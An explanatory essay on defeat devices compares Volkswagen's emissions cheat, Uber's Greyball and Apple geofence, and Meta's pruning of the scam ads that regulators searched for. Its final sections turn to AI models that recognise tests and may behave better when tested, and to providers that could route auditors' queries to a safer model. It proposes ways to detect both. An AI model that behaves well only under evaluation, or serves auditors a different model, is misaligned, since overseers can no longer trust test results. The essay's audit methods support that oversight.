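Volkswagen used what American emissions law calls a defeat device. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes this as an auxiliary emission control device that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in "normal vehicle operation and use". An auxiliary device is any design element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature in order to turn on, turn off or adjust part of the emission controls. The definition makes exceptions for protecting the vehicle from damage or accidents, for starting the engine, for some emergency vehicles, and for conditions that the official tests already substantially include.

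Greyball falls outside this definition because it had nothing to do with a car's emissions. It also ran on Uber's servers and changed what people saw on their phones, whereas the definition of "element of design" covers computer software and hardware "on a motor vehicle or motor vehicle engine". A lawyer could argue that this last phrase applies only to the hardware, but Greyball still didn't control any emissions.

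The definition doesn't fit Greyball well even as an analogy, because it is aimed at a product that works worse in normal use than in the official test. Applied to ride-hailing, it would cover a company that sent inspectors its best drivers and everyone else its worst, which Portland looked for in its audit. Greyball altered the service only for officials and left it unchanged for normal customers.

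Under the definition, a regulator need only show that a device weakens the controls in normal driving and that no exception applies, not that the device recognises a test or was intended to deceive anyone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), once the EPA chose a car design for investigation, the manufacturer had to show that the design did not unnecessarily weaken the controls outside the test. A similar rule for Uber would have made the company prove that inspectors could use its app like anyone else. Portland instead had to work out what Uber had done from whatever records the company supplied.

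Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The size of the fraud explains much of these amounts, but the government also had a law that already prohibited the device, while prosecutors looking into Greyball had to try to apply laws written for other purposes.

### How to catch each kind of software

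Changing the test can expose software that recognises tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, measured what Volkswagen's diesel cars emitted in use. The high readings led the EPA and California's air regulator to demand an explanation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, Volkswagen then admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

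A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its regular checks. For heavy vehicles, the Code of Federal Regulations expressly lets the agency use driving cycles and conditions that resemble normal use when it suspects such a device. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that lets governments and outsiders look for suspicious changes by testing the vehicle, without reading its code. A small change to the test may be enough to expose a device. For example, Contag and colleagues found one in the Fiat 500X that relied on a timer, and a longer test could expose that kind.

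Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers who studied the firmware, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". Regulators still need it, though, because road readings are difficult to compare. A car that emits more on a steep road in heavy traffic may just be working harder. It makes sense to keep the standard test for comparing cars and add unpredictable ones to check that its results reflect normal driving.

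Greyball tagged an inspector's account, so he could not have exposed it by changing the test. Going to another street, waiting until midnight or asking for a longer ride would not have removed the tag. He needed help from somebody Uber did not recognise. Volkswagen's software detected the test itself, so a stranger running the standard test would have got the same clean result as an inspector.

It is hard to find an observer whom the company won't recognise. Even a new phone and account can be a clue, as they were for Uber. Residents who already use the app would be better, because they have a history of normal rides. Unlike the volunteers in Tampa, they should not come from taxi companies. Inspectors can also work without the app, as Portland's did at the airport, but only where drivers wait in a known place.

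### How suspicious are four cancellations?

The Portland Bureau of Transportation quotes a sworn statement from an inspector whose four bookings were all cancelled. How suspicious that is depends on how often ordinary riders' bookings were cancelled that evening. If the rate was 10 per cent and each cancellation was independent, the chance of four in a row would be 1 in 10,000. At 30 per cent it would be about 1 in 120, and at 50 per cent 1 in 16. The true rate is unknown, but it may have been high because demand was reportedly heavy.

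The cancellations may also have had a common cause, because the inspector made all four bookings from the same place within half an hour. A shortage of drivers could have affected all four, or a single driver may have received several of his requests and declined them for the same reason.

Suppose that one evening in ten is chaotic and riders lose 90 per cent of their bookings, while on other evenings they lose about 1 per cent. The average is still about 10 per cent. But an inspector who goes out on a random evening now has about a 1 in 15 chance of losing four bookings in a row, because he will probably lose all four if the evening is chaotic.

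The chance that Uber was innocent differs from the 1 in 10,000 figure, even if that figure is correct, because it also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that Uber was blocking officials. Suppose the inspector first put the chance of blocking at 1 per cent, and that blocking always makes a booking fail. Four failures would raise his estimate to about 99 per cent if ordinary cancellations were independent and happened 10 per cent of the time, but to only about 13 per cent with the chaotic evenings.

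Paired bookings would be much better evidence. An inspector and an ordinary rider stand side by side and request the same trip at the same time, so a shortage of drivers or drivers' dislike of short trips affects them both. Only pairs in which one person gets a car and the other doesn't help show whether the inspector's account matters. If the account makes no difference, each person is equally likely to be the one without a car. With four such pairs, the chance that the inspector fails to get a car every time is then 1 in 16. With ten, it is 1 in 1,024.

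Those odds look less impressive than 1 in 10,000, but calculating them doesn't require guessing the normal cancellation rate. Two people standing together may compete for the only car nearby, so they should toss a coin to decide who requests a ride first. They should also move between attempts, so that one driver's choices don't decide several pairs. Their accounts should be about equally old, because a company may treat new customers with more suspicion for reasons unrelated to inspectors. They can also photograph their maps before booking, which might reveal ghost cars.

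### Uber's fence around Apple

In April 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber had also deceived Apple. Uber had been identifying individual iPhones even after their owners had deleted its app and erased the phone, a practice called fingerprinting that broke Apple's rules. According to the newspaper's account, carried in Benton's *Uber's CEO Plays With Fire*, Travis Kalanick told his engineers to draw a geofence around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California. Uber then disguised its code for anyone inside the fence, so Apple's employees there could not see the fingerprinting.

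Apple found out anyway, and in early 2015 its chief executive, Tim Cook, told Kalanick to stop or have Uber's app removed from the App Store, according to The New Daily's *Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick plays with fire* (2017). Kalanick gave in.

Gruber (2017) reports separate evidence for the fingerprinting: Will Strafach found that a 2014 version of the app read the iPhone's serial number through functions that Apple does not let outside developers use. This does not confirm the geofence, for which the Times remains the source. *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App* (Lui, 2017) quotes Uber's reply that it had used fingerprinting against fraud, for example by drivers in China who booked fake rides on stolen phones to earn bonuses. Uber denied tracking people who had deleted the app, but did not mention the geofence. The claims about tracking need some caution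 because the Times later amended its article, as *NYTs silently corrects Uber story, but company still faces privacy outrage* (Bracy) points out.

If the report is right, Uber used the fence to hide from particular people based on their location, as it did with Greyball. But it was hiding what its product did, as Volkswagen was, rather than refusing anyone a service. Gruber suspects that the real target was Apple's routine review of new apps, and that Uber assumed, perhaps wrongly, that all the reviewers worked in Cupertino. In that case, Uber was using location to detect a test as much as to identify particular people.

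Whether Uber was targeting inspectors or detecting a test, the remedy was to check the app from another location. Apple engineers working outside the headquarters discovered the trick, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's Tim Cook reportedly threatened Travis Kalanick with pulling Uber*. Being elsewhere kept them from being recognised as observers and also changed the conditions of the test.

### Meta and the regulators' searches

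A Reuters report that Carrier Management (2025) republished describes a more ambiguous case. In 2024, Japanese regulators were worried about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. They searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on its platforms, to check how well the company was dealing with the scams. Internal documents seen by Reuters show that Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent.

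By the end they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared. Meta then used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), another copy of the Reuters report.

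Meta did not deny that its staff searched the library for scams. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The deleted scams could no longer cheat anybody, which is an important difference from Volkswagen, whose cars went back to polluting after the test.

But the deletions could still mislead a regulator who took the search results as a sample of the whole platform. Suppose the platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches find nothing, although 95 per cent of the scams are still there. In the documents, staff wrote of making problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists, which supports this concern.

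Meta's method was closer to the Volkswagen case than to Greyball, since Meta knew roughly what the test would be and prepared for it. The method did not depend on who was searching, so a Japanese official and a teenager who typed the same words would have seen the same results. Meta also changed its system so that any advertisement appearing in a new search went through its checks again, which meant that anyone's search improved the results.

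A regulator could avoid this problem by using unexpected search terms or, better, by checking a random sample of all the advertisements people see. Taiwan has built its own AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms, which could cover far more than a few familiar keywords. Regulators can also count victims, since Meta can't improve that figure by cleaning up its search results. In February 2024 police in Singapore reported that over 90 per cent of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. Stone said that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in a year, which is better evidence for Meta than a clean search, though it comes from the company.

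### AI models that recognise a test

Developers test a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Some tests put the model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could hide a mistake from its employer. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, several leading models could often tell such tests apart from ordinary use, and some wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

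When an AI model detects a test, the case resembles Volkswagen's because the clues are in the test. The company invented for the test may have an unlikely name, or the chance to misbehave may be too convenient. The model doesn't need to know who is testing it, and any change in its behaviour happens inside the product.

Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into a part that detects a test and a part that changes the car's behaviour. An AI model that recognises a test but acts the same as usual has only the first part, so recognition alone doesn't prove that its test results are misleading. In some experiments, researchers suppressed activity inside a model that seemed to represent being tested. Some models then behaved worse, which suggests that their good results had depended partly on recognising the test. But suppressing that activity may also disrupt the model in other ways, so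 this is weaker evidence than finding a switch in a car's firmware.

Unlike the Volkswagen software, this behaviour can arise without anyone programming it. Models learn from text, some of it about AI tests, and developers then reward them for doing well on artificial tasks. A model could learn to behave well when a situation looks like one of those tasks and less reliably when it doesn't. There might be no line of code or incriminating email to find. A law that required proof of intent would miss this, but one modelled on the definition of a defeat device could cover it, because that definition is based on what the product does.

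Recognising tests could greatly change a model's results. For example, a model might misbehave in 10 per cent of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tasks in a test, it will misbehave in only 2 per cent of them and look five times safer than it is. In a more realistic test, where it recognises 40 per cent, the figure will rise to 6 per cent. A developer who ran both would have reason to suspect that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, although the two tests might also differ in other ways. Developers can also build tests from real requests or study what a model does for its actual users, though users' privacy limits how far they can take this.

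### AI companies that recognise an auditor

Outside auditors often have to test a model through an API, which lets them send questions to the model while it runs on the provider's computers. The provider can see which account sent the questions and who paid for it. A dishonest provider could therefore send a regulator's questions to a more cautious model and everyone else's to the usual one. This would be very like Greyball, with the decision made on the company's servers. Asking more varied questions would not expose the switch, because it would depend on the account and not on the questions.

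Some developers publish their models for anyone to run. Auditors can then run their own copy and test statistically whether a provider's API is using the same model. Researchers have found providers whose answers differed measurably from those of the published version. This doesn't prove cheating, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money. Companies also test new versions on some of their customers, as Uber did with its app.

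If a developer keeps its model private, auditors have no such copy, but they can compare accounts, as with the paired bookings. They send the same questions from an account the provider knows and from ordinary customers' accounts. They need many questions because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the ordinary model gives a dangerous answer 5 per cent of the time and the auditors' version does so 1 per cent of the time, 100 questions to each would be expected to produce five dangerous answers against one, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000 questions to each, the auditors would expect 50 against 10, which is very unlikely to be luck.

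Questions are much cheaper than taxi rides, so auditors can afford to ask a thousand. But that many from one account would look suspicious, so the auditors would have to spread them over many customers' accounts. They should also leave their employer's name out of the questions, or the model itself might identify them as auditors. Some researchers propose using secure hardware to certify which model produced an answer. Ordinary customers would need the same certificates, because otherwise a provider could give auditors a special model and truthfully certify it.
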